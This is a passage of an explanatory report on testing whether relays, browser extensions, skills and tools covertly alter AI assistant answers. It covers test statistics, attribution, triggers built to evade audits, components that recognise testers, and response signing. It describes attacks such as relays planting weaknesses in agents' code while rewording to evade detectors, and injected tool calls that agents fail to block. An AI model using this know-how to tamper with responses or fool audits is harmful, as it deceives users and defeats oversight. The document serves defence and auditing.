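A relay could therefore replace a quarter of Astra's answers with those of Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, and almost always pass. Luna's training data are more recent than Astra's, so questions about recent events didn't distinguish the two. Even replacing every answer lowered the score by no more than 20 points in most simulations, so replacing a quarter would lower it by about five. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 97% to 92% takes about 320 answers per arm, but this test had 125.

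Wu and colleagues call these rates optimistic, mainly because they chose questions that the cheaper models had got wrong, then used those same wrong answers in the mixtures. Some of the mistakes were probably bad luck, and the cheaper models would do better on a second attempt. The researchers had at most three answers per question from each cheaper model, so the simulations repeated the same few mistakes many times. They also ran each simulated test on its own, without the correction for multiple comparisons that they applied to the real relays. A real relay might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the official model.

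The researchers point out that the rates aren't upper limits either. For Astra, the official answers in the mixtures came from a later batch that scored 99%, while the comparison batch scored 97%. This difference probably hid part of the drop the test was meant to detect.

### From relays to extensions

A tester can build the same kind of simulation for the office worker's extension by mixing clean answers with answers from a seeded extension. Suppose the paying company comes first in 20% of clean answers and in every altered one. An extension that alters one answer in eight would raise the share to 30%. A test with 290 runs per arm should detect that increase about 80% of the time. To avoid the relay study's double use of answers, the tester should choose the questions from one batch of answers and estimate the detection rate from another. Repeating the whole test a week or two later, with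 new clean runs, is also worthwhile.

The test has to measure which company benefits from the answers. The relay study's measure wouldn't work here because that study's questions had correct answers. A list of payroll providers usually has no single correct order, and an extension can promote one of them without adding a false statement. The test questions also have to be about payroll, whereas a relay that swaps the model to save money can affect answers on any subject.

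The cause of a difference is easier to establish for an extension than for separate services, which Wu and colleagues had to compare. Separate services may differ in their instructions and settings as well as in the model. A tester can add and remove an extension on the same computer, with the same account and in random order, so a difference larger than chance would explain most likely comes from the extension. For many assistants, the tester can then use the stored conversations to help locate the change, but a relay's customer can't do this without the provider's help.

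For a summariser, the tester has to compare two changes, one for the paying company and one for a rival, as in the contract example. Each change has its own random error, so finding a ten-point gap between them takes roughly twice as many runs in each group as finding a single ten-point change. With four groups instead of two, the whole test takes about four times as many runs.

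## What a positive or a clean result establishes

Suppose the office worker's firm compares its whole set-up with a bare assistant and finds that the set-up lists one payroll company first twice as often. This positive result establishes a difference under the test conditions. On its own, it doesn't establish which component caused the difference, whether anyone intended it or whether it harmed a user.

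### From a difference to a cause

After a positive result, the tester should first repeat the test, because most positive results are false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose a firm screens 100 extensions, two of which manipulate answers, using a test that detects 80% of manipulative extensions and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average, the firm flags 1.6 manipulative extensions and 4.9 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the flags are wrong. If it tests the flagged extensions again with new questions, about 84% of those flagged twice are manipulative.

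Repeating a test doesn't help if the test itself is flawed, because the same mistake can recur. In a test by Wu and colleagues, the researchers' own program sent both a relay and the official service an instruction not to search the web. The relay's answers mentioned this instruction, which made it look as if the relay had added it. A tester who finds a suspicious clue should check whether it also appears in the clean reference.

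If the difference persists, the tester removes the components one at a time. This can mislead when two of them act together. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes two tools, neither of which behaves maliciously alone. One defines a variable for a secret key, and the other reads it without declaring this. Two components can also duplicate each other, so removing either changes nothing and the tester wrongly clears both. Testing every combination catches both problems, and with three components there are eight combinations to test.

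In this invented example, the firm uses the extension, a skill for comparing suppliers, and a relay. The skill tells the assistant to prefer "certified partners", and the extension adds that phrase to the paying company's pages before the assistant reads them in the browser.

| Extension | Skill | Relay | Paying company named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 20% |
| On | Off | Off | 21% |
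| Off | On | Off | 19% |
| Off | Off | On | 20% |
| On | On | Off | 41% |
| On | Off | On | 20% |
| Off | On | On | 21% |
| On | On | On | 40% |

No component raises the share much on its own. Removing either the extension or the skill from the full set-up brings the share back to about 20%, while removing the relay makes almost no difference. The extension and the skill therefore cause the rise together.

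Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit by averaging what each component adds over every order in which the tester could switch the components on. Here the extension and the skill get about ten percentage points each and the relay gets almost none. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) tried the method on a simulated system with a known cause, and it gave nearly equal values, 0.44 and 0.45, to two steps that acted together. Equal credit doesn't mean that the extension and the skill are equally to blame, because a preference for certified partners may be reasonable, and the extension exploits it with a false label.

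Testing eight configurations at 290 runs each takes 2,320 runs, and each extra component doubles that total. With ten components, it makes more sense to switch them off in groups first, then test all combinations of only the few that still look suspicious.

Next, the tester restores an earlier version of the suspected component. If the difference disappears with the old version and returns with the new one, the update probably caused it. If the difference remains, the cause may predate the update or be on a server that both versions use.

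The tester then looks for the responsible code or text. To test a suspicious sentence in a tool description, the tester can replay a saved conversation several times with the sentence and several times without it. The replays with the sentence serve as a control, because an AI agent may behave differently on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar control. Its method returns an agent to the moment before one action, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue, five times in all. It then does the same with the original action as a placebo.

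A fault may occur well before it becomes visible. Shah notes that the step where an assistant carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where it decided on it, and that the best AI judges identify the responsible step only about 14% of the time on one benchmark. If the assistant calls tool B for no good reason, the cause could be a sentence in a skill it loaded earlier. *AttriGuard* (2026) warns that attackers can easily manipulate attributions based on plausibility, and recommends testing what caused each tool call.

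Sometimes the tester can't find the responsible code because it runs on a server. The tester can still attribute the difference to the component, but can't explain how the component produced it.

### Intent and harm

A component can slant answers without its maker intending it. A summariser that drops the last item in every list, for example, hurts whichever company the assistant listed last. The tester can check for this by swapping the companies' positions. A bug is the more likely explanation if the effect stays with the position, and less likely but still possible if it follows the paying company.

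Better evidence of intent would be a company's name in the code, a commission paid by the company that benefits, or code that behaves differently when it detects a tester. Deliberate code may still come from someone other than the extension's maker. For example, an attacker published the malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension from Cyberhaven's own account. A finding should therefore describe what the component did. Establishing who wanted it usually takes contracts, payment records or internal messages, which a tester rarely has.

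Whether the change harmed anyone depends on what happened after the answers appeared. Suppose staff have asked 60 payroll questions since the update, and the extension raises the share of answers that name the paying company first by 20 percentage points. The extension then caused about 12 more answers to name that company first. The test doesn't show which 12, or whether anyone chose a worse provider because of them. To find out, the firm would have to look at what people bought and what the alternatives would have cost. Even if nobody lost money, the change can still be covert manipulation, because the definition doesn't require harm.

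### Preserving evidence and notifying others

The tester should save the evidence before updating or removing anything:

- the installed package with its version number and hash, and a copy of the whole browser profile
- the stored and displayed text of the affected answers, with times, model names and account settings
- the tool lists, skill files, tool calls and results that the client received
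- for a relay, its address and every request and reply
- all the test runs, including failed ones, and the scoring rules

Crosley advises removing passwords from these records and storing the records where the relay can't reach them. They take up little space, about 1.26 KB per entry in a controlled test Crosley describes.

The browser profile matters because the package may not contain the malicious code. GhostPoster, a family of malicious Firefox extensions, downloaded its main code after installation. According to SecurityWeek, it kept that code encrypted in the browser's storage. Koi's *Inside GhostPoster* concludes that investigators would need to observe the extensions' malicious behavior as it happens.

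The tester should report a positive result first to the firm's security team and the affected users, because they can stop using the component. The store or registry that distributes it can remove it for everyone, and the model provider can check its own copy of the answers. The tester should also tell the maker, especially if someone may have stolen its account. But a maker who controls a server can quietly switch the behaviour off, so the tester should finish the repeat test before contacting the maker, unless users are in immediate danger. If the component also took personal data, the firm may have a legal duty to report it.

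It is fairer to decide in advance what evidence would justify publicly naming a component. Wu and colleagues had a criterion for disclosing confirmed injections. They confirmed none, so they published their results without naming the relays and kept the list of names for confidential checks.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

If a component alters a share q of answers, the probability that n independent runs all come out clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the exact formula:

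upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit | Chance of missing a manipulation that affects one request in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 97% |
| 299 | 1% | 74% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 3,332 | 0.09% | 4% |

The last row matches the relay study, in which Wu and colleagues confirmed no injected content in 3,332 replies. The limit of 0.09% comes from a method that, if researchers repeated such a study many times, would give a limit at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.09%.

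Wu and colleagues stress that their figure isn't an upper limit on actual malicious content. The researchers reviewed in context only the 91 relay replies that automatic filters flagged. If the filters caught half of all injections, the limit would double to 0.18%. The calculation also treats the replies as independent, although they came from repeated prompts to the same relays.

Kaur argues that nobody can judge how much evidence a clean result provides without a positive control, such as a set of seeded manipulations. If a check catches 59 out of 59 seeded manipulations, we can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of manipulations of that kind.

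The formula also assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. A tester who stops when the results look good enough needs a different calculation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses upper limits on the chance of meeting a kind of failure that no earlier run has shown, and these limits remain valid whenever testing stops.

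The hardest condition to meet is that the runs resemble ordinary use. Kaur shows that a clean result on one kind of request puts no limit on the rate of manipulation for another kind. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes a similar point about audits of AI agents, which rely on an assumption about real use that they don't test. An extension or tool can be designed to break this assumption by manipulating outputs only when a test is unlikely to be running.

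### Triggers that avoid tests

GhostPoster delayed and randomized its malicious activity. ThaiCERT's *GhostPoster Malware Hides Malicious Code in Logos of 17 Firefox Extensions* (2025) says that the extensions stayed dormant for about 48 hours, while Koi reports that the malicious code became active only after more than six days. SecurityWeek reports that the extensions downloaded this code in only 10% of successful connections to the attackers' server. A test that covered one connection would therefore miss the download 90% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to below 5% takes 29 connections, or about a month of testing at one connection a day.

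Long test runs on several computers help catch delayed behaviour of this kind. Moving a test computer's clock forward can trigger a timer in the extension's code, but not one on a server. A long clean record is still only weak evidence that an extension is safe. LayerX's *Browser Extensions Gone Rogue* describes 17 more extensions from the same campaign, some of them active for up to five years. According to an advisory from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, the DarkSpectre extensions operated legitimately for years before turning malicious.

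If a trigger counts calls, the most requests sent from any one account matters more than the total across all accounts. One router in the survey by Liu and colleagues began injecting code only after 50 requests. A tester who split 500 requests evenly among 20 new accounts would send 25 from each and never reach that trigger. Keeping a few accounts in use for months helps, but a tool's maker can always set a higher threshold.

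The trigger can also be something the user says later. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests hidden instructions that stay dormant until the user's next message, such as "thanks". A test with only one user message per conversation would never activate them, so some test conversations should continue after the first answer.

Manipulation aimed only at certain users or topics is harder to test for. It helps to test the likely targets separately, using questions and account settings from real use. But ten topics, five countries and two types of account make 100 combinations, and testing each one 299 times takes 29,900 runs. The tests could still miss a component that targets one named person.

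A component may also recognise the tester. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, shows how this affects an audit. If the component misbehaves at a rate p, recognises a share d of the test runs, and cuts its rate by a fraction ε in those runs, then:

rate in the test = p × (1 − dε)

Suppose an extension alters 1% of real answers, but recognises 90% of test runs and leaves those unaltered. It then alters only 0.1% of test answers. The chance that 299 test runs all come out clean is 74%, compared with 5% if the extension could not recognise tests.

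A canary account, which exists only to reveal tampering, makes a test harder to recognize because it looks like an ordinary employee's account and uses an ordinary internet connection. deVadoss proposes going further with a sealed audit, in which the auditor secretly chooses a random sample of real requests in advance and judges the results afterwards. The component can't treat the sampled requests differently because it can't tell which ones they are. The firm could do this for an extension by comparing stored and displayed answers in a random sample of staff conversations, with the staff's consent.

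A sealed audit works only if someone can judge each result afterwards, and a relay's customer often can't do that without the provider's copy. An extension might also detect the screen-recording software. deVadoss tested the sealed audit only on simulated data.

A clean result applies only to the component as it was when tested, because later updates can change its behaviour. The tester should repeat the test whenever the component's version or fingerprint changes, and on a schedule if a server controls its behaviour. deVadoss would give every result an expiry date for the same reason. Neither measure covers the time between tests.

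Retesting can also let a bad component through. Suppose a component manipulates answers so often that it has only a 5% chance of passing each test. If the firm tests up to 20 successive versions, each still manipulating answers as often, and approves the first one that passes, it has a 64% chance of approving one. A failed test should therefore count against later versions until someone has found and removed the cause.

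### Whether testing can prove absence

No number of clean runs can prove that a component never manipulates answers. Any test is finite, so someone could write a trigger that none of its runs would activate. A developer who knows the usual test methods can choose a trigger to evade them.

This argument is correct, but a firm doesn't need proof that manipulation is absent to make a decision. An upper limit on its rate is often enough, and clean results are good evidence about whether manipulation is common. By Kaur's calculation, 520 clean runs are about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as they are if it is 1%. But they are only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the same test provides little evidence about rare manipulation.

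Testing also reduces what a manipulator can earn. If the firm runs 299 payroll questions every month, an extension that can't distinguish the tests from real questions would have to alter fewer than about one payroll answer in 5,200 to have an even chance of going undetected for a year. At that rate, it would earn its maker very little in commissions.

A test can also rule out specific claims. If someone alleges that version 4.1 always puts the paying company first, a single answer that puts another company first disproves the claim. Reading the code can rule out more, if all of it is available and none of the behaviour depends on a server.

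These replies are strongest against a maker who wants commissions from many users and so must manipulate often, but weak against an attacker who needs to change only one answer for one person. They also depend on the tests looking like ordinary use, so a firm that always tests from the same new account gets much less protection than the number of runs suggests.

### Demonstrations and prevalence

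A laboratory demonstration shows that a manipulation is possible and how large its effect was in one set-up. It can't show how common the manipulation is. The ToolTweak experiments, for example, measured how much rewritten metadata can raise a tool's selection share, but not how many toolmakers rewrite their metadata for that purpose.

To estimate prevalence, researchers have to sample components that people use and count components instead of replies. The 3,332 replies in the relay study came from 20 relays. If each relay either injects content or doesn't, finding none that do among 20 gives an upper limit of about 14%, even in a random sample, which this wasn't. That result is consistent with the rate Liu and colleagues found, which was nine in 428, or 2.1%. If 2.1% of all relays injected content, a random sample of 20 would include none that do about 65% of the time.

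The share of components that are malicious also doesn't measure the risk to users, because one popular extension can reach more people than a hundred obscure ones. LayerX counts more than 840,000 downloads for the additional GhostPoster extensions, but a download count doesn't show how many people had the malicious code running.

### Wording the findings

Words such as "confirmed" or "safe" can easily overstate what a test found. Wu and colleagues label a difference "confirmed" if it is statistically significant and larger than 20 percentage points. They explain that the label doesn't mean they verified a swapped model, but a reader who sees only the results table could miss this. It is clearer to give the numbers and conditions, then say what remains unknown.

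The two model statements below concern different versions of the same invented extension.

> From 7 to 11 September 2026, the testers put 290 payroll questions to the assistant with version 4.2 of the extension and the same 290 without it. The displayed answer named Company X first 87 times (30%) with the extension and 58 times (20%) without it, a difference of 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval: about 3 to 17). The difference appeared again with new questions two weeks later and disappeared when the testers restored version 4.1. This positive result is strong evidence that version 4.2 caused the assistant's displayed answers to name Company X first more often under these conditions. It does not establish who introduced the change, whether they intended this effect, or whether any user chose a different provider because of it.

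> This clean finding covers 299 different payroll questions that the testers put to the assistant from 3 to 28 August 2026, with version 4.1 of the extension and ordinary staff accounts and connections. No displayed answer added a company to the stored answer or reordered the companies in it. The same check caught all 59 seeded changes of these kinds. If the questions were independent and typical of those that staff ask about payroll, the extension made such changes in no more than about 1% of answers, at 95% confidence. The finding does not cover other topics, omitted facts, behaviour that avoids tests, or later versions. It expires on 28 November 2026 or at the next update, whichever comes first.

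## Proving where an answer came from

The checks described so far look for signs of manipulation in the software or in the answers, and a small, plausible change can escape them. With a digital signature, the model provider attaches a code to each reply, and the receiver uses the code to check that nobody has altered the reply on the way. This check doesn't depend on whether the reply looks suspicious, so it catches subtle changes as easily as crude ones.

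### Signing and signed e-mail

To sign replies, the provider creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a linked public key, which it publishes. It hashes each reply, as in the fingerprinting of tool definitions, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The receiver hashes the reply that arrived and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches. If anyone has changed a signed word, the check fails. A relay can read the reply, but it can't sign an altered version because it lacks the private key.

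E-mail has the same problem, since a message may pass through several servers on its way to the reader. Under the DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) standard, the sender's mail server signs the message and the sender's domain publishes the public key. A valid signature shows that the signed parts came from that domain unchanged, but not that they are true.

A dishonest server could also delete the signature, and the receiver wouldn't know there had been one. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) explains that e-mail deals with this through a published policy on what receivers should do when a signature is missing or invalid.

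### Why plausible changes pass content checks

*Rewriting the Response Path* describes a relay that changes one part of a reply that a coding agent would act on, then has the same model reword the surrounding text to match. The paper tests the relay with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On APPS, a set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted weakness.

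Content detectors did badly. The best one flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 30% of 353 altered replies on APPS and 9% of 58 on real bug fixes for Django, a web framework. A set of fixed security rules caught none. The detectors had little to find because the altered code was valid and plausible.

The paper's own results suggest that such tampering can sometimes be detected afterwards, although the paper claims that it can't be. The two-sample test by Gao and colleagues, which looks for differences in wording, flagged 54% of the runs with altered replies. The rewording also roughly doubled the number of tokens used on each affected turn. A customer with their own provider account might notice this in the usage records, but only after the agent had acted.

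*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, from July 2026, measured how often agents carry out altered instructions. The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls and inserted them, one per run, into recorded sessions on three programming tasks. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of them in any permission mode tested. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this through an instruction to the model, which can't stop a call that a relay adds after the model replies. The agents' built-in reviews also failed, because the review requests went through the same relay, which could tamper with them too.

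Outside checks on Claude Code worked better. A list of approved websites and packages blocked 31–44% of the malicious calls, and separate language models, contacted directly instead of through the relay, blocked 39–64%. But 9–53% of the calls these models blocked were harmless.

These figures don't show how often relays attack. Many of the test calls were also openly dangerous, such as a command to download and run a remote script. A search term changed to favour one payroll company would probably be harder for a reviewer to spot.

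### How sign-c works

*Rewriting the Response Path* proposes a scheme called sign-c, which signs only the parts of a reply that cause actions. It uses a gateway at the provider's end and a small program, called a shim, next to the assistant. Suppose the model replies with a call to tool B:

1. The gateway extracts the tool call, with its identifier, name and arguments, and the model's stated reason for ending its reply. It puts them in a standard form.
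2. It signs a hash of this form together with a hash of the request and the session and turn numbers.
3. The relay forwards the reply and the signature.
4. The shim rebuilds the standard form from the reply that arrived. It passes the call to the assistant only if everything matches.

If the relay reorders the fields or changes the spacing, the standard form stays the same and the call goes through. But if it adds "certified partners" to the search terms, the check fails and the assistant never runs the search.

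The session and turn numbers stop the relay from reusing an old reply. The hash of the request stops it from sending the provider a different question and passing off the correctly signed answer as a reply to the original one.

To detect a missing signature, the shim stores the provider's public key and a rule that every reply on this route must be signed. It therefore rejects an unsigned reply rather than accepting it as coming from a provider that doesn't sign. The relay can still block all replies, but the user would notice. The key and the rule have to reach the shim through a channel the relay doesn't control. If the relay's operator also supplies the firm's chat software, the firm needs to get the shim from someone else.

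| Measure | Result | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| Altered replies rejected | All | 353 from APPS and 58 from Django |
| Genuine replies wrongly rejected | None | 694 from AgentDojo, a set of everyday agent tasks, and the unaltered originals of the APPS and Django replies |
| Added delay | 2.97 milliseconds (median) | AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, which took a median of 17.8 seconds to reply |

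The delay is 0.0167% of the model's response time. The researchers ran both the relay, based on the widely used open-source program new-api, and the signing gateway, so no model provider took part. They tested only two kinds of harmless reformatting, changes to field order and spacing. A relay that reassembles streamed replies or converts them between providers' formats might cause false rejections. Even for traffic similar to that tested, the false rejection rate could be as high as about 0.4%, the 95% upper limit given no false rejections in 694 replies, if the replies were independent.

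The perfect rejection rate follows from the cryptography and applies only to what the gateway signs, which under sign-c doesn't include ordinary prose. A relay could therefore rewrite the payroll recommendation that the office worker reads, and the shim would accept it. The researchers left prose out because including it made the shim reject every reformatted reply in their tests.

### Signing the whole answer

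Other schemes do cover prose. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes one that signs the complete response after converting its data to a standard form, so differences in field order and spacing don't affect the signature. If a trusted intermediary has to change the answer, for example to remove confidential details, it adds its own signed receipt linking the original to the new version. For a streamed answer, the hash at each step depends on all the earlier pieces, so deleting or reordering a piece changes the final hash. Guan has tested a prototype on simulated services.

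Flores proposes a stricter seal that covers the exact bytes of the answer, so any reformatting breaks it. The seal includes a hash of the request as the provider received it, which would reveal a swapped question. But Flores treats a mismatch as something to report, not a reason to reject the answer, because legitimate intermediaries often add instructions to requests. Someone then has to judge whether the change was legitimate, the kind of judgement signatures were meant to avoid. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft dated 7 August 2026, not an adopted standard.

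No major provider appears to sign its ordinary API responses today. *Rewriting the Response Path* reports that providers attach no codes of this kind. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks for signed responses, and nobody who replies knows of a way to get them. One person objects that OpenAI would have to protect a signing key across thousands of servers, and the user suggests a separate signing service to keep the key off those servers. The open-source library *llm sign* can check signed responses, but its documentation notes that not every service signs them.

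A partial substitute appears in the same thread, where the user says OpenAI can store a response for the customer's own project to retrieve later by its ID. A firm that sends its own OpenAI account's traffic through a relay could fetch the stored response directly and compare it with the one the relay delivered. It should also check which request the stored response answered, since the relay could supply the ID of an answer to a different question. A firm that doesn't need a relay can simply connect to the provider directly.

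### Attested gateways

An attested gateway protects the whole conversation without help from the model provider. It is a relay that handles the text inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. The hardware issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that includes a hash of the program in the enclave. Before sending the prompt, the client checks that this hash matches the hash of a program it trusts. The relay's operator can still manage accounts and billing, but can't edit the model's answers.

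Xie, Wu and colleagues built a gateway of this kind called AEGIS (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026). Its trusted part is only 851 lines of code, and it passes text through unchanged to providers whose addresses are fixed in the program. AEGIS blocked all four kinds of relay attack the researchers tried and added about six milliseconds per request. The researchers planted ten faults in the code to see whether customers could audit it with a coding agent. One agent found eight and another found all ten.

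Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, describe a way to check a gateway that can switch between models. The customer states in advance which services may answer and when the gateway may switch, for example only if the first service times out. After each answer, the enclave signs a record of the services it tried, the usage and expected charge, and a hash of the full text. The client checks the record against the customer's rules. This could expose a gateway that secretly uses a cheaper model, although the record can't prove which model an outside provider ran.

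In a test on one computer with a simulated provider, the gateway added 0.442 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time. The researchers also completed 30 live requests through an enclave on Amazon's cloud, but each request allowed only one service, so none involved switching between services.

Both systems are prototypes. Other attested gateways exist, and Wang and Tian cite open-source software from OpenGradient that also signs responses. Xie and colleagues argue that existing gateways let the client verify the enclave only after sending the prompt, which is too late to keep the prompt private. A relay operator who wants to alter answers has no reason to install any of these systems, so customers would have to demand them.

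### Signed tool definitions

A stored fingerprint shows that tool B's definition has changed since the firm approved it, but not who changed it. *Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution* (2026) proposes digital signatures for tool definitions and append-only logs, which allow new entries but no deletions. If tool B's maker signed the definition, the firm could detect a relay's edit on the first day, before the firm had a fingerprint to compare.

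A public log could also help against servers that change their definitions after a few calls, as the Deadbugz server did. If clients accepted only logged definitions, a server's maker would have to publish the malicious version in the log, where reviewers could find it.

*System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (Tretyakov, 2026) extends the idea to any text an assistant reads. Software would check the text's signature and the firm's access rules before passing the text to the model. If the payroll company signed its contract and an extension deleted the penalty clause, the signature check would fail. The check would have to run outside the extension's reach.

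| Approach | What it protects | Who has to adopt it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKIM | Signed parts of an e-mail | Sender and receiver | In wide use |
| sign-c | Requests and tool calls | Model provider and customer | Prototype |
| AEX | Complete responses | Model provider and customer | Prototype |
| Flores's seal | Complete responses | Model provider and customer | Draft |
| AEGIS; Wang and Tian's gateway | Conversation inside the relay | Relay operator and customer | Prototypes |
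| Signed tool definitions | Tool metadata | Tool maker and client | Research proposal |

### What a valid signature leaves open

An extension can still edit the answer on the screen after the firm's chat page has verified it, and could add a false "verified" label. *Rewriting the Response Path* and Wang and Tian both exclude malicious software on the user's side from their guarantees. A signature on the whole answer would still help a tester, who could compare the screen with a copy that no relay has altered.

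A signature on a summary also doesn't cover what happened to the sources beforehand. If the extension removes the penalty clause before the assistant reads the contract, the provider will sign an accurate summary of an incomplete document. If the extension adds a sentence to the prompt, the shim will sign it as though the office worker had typed it. Guan stresses that a valid signature doesn't prove that an answer is true, that no hidden prompts influenced it or that a particular model produced it. But if the signature covers the request and the firm has saved a copy, the firm can later prove that the clause was missing from the text the model received.

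Tool B's maker can sign a slanted description. "This tool must be used to compare business software" would pass the check, and so would signed search results with paying customers at the top. A signature does make it harder for the maker to deny having written the text. Flores makes the same point about a provider that signs a false model name, since the customer then has lasting evidence of the claim.

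A signature also does not prevent a malicious update from someone who controls the key. A signing key could have passed to QuickLens's new owner along with the extension. But in Cyberhaven's case, a signing key kept separate from the store account might have blocked the update.

Attestation has the same limit. Xie and colleagues point out that it proves which code is running but not that the code is harmless. A client can refuse any version that nobody has audited, but then someone has to audit every update.

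The table shows how these limits apply at each point where third-party software can intervene. The middle column applies only if the relevant parties have adopted signing, and they mostly haven't for AI assistants.

| Point on the route | Changes that signatures can reveal | What still needs comparison or inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Typed prompt | A relay's edits, if the user's software signs the request | An extension's edits before signing: compare the typed text with the outgoing request |
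| Pages and search results open in the browser | Edits to a page that its publisher signed | Unsigned pages: compare with a clean browser |
| Tool metadata and skills | Edits by anyone without the maker's key | Slanted wording and malicious updates: read the text and code, and measure selection shares |
| Tool result | A relay's edits, if the tool's maker signs results | Missing or reordered entries: compare with independent relevance ratings |
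| Response in transit | A relay's edits to the signed parts; an attested gateway prevents edits inside the relay | Unsigned prose: compare with the provider's copy |
| Text on the screen | None directly | An extension's edits: compare the screen with the signed or stored answer |
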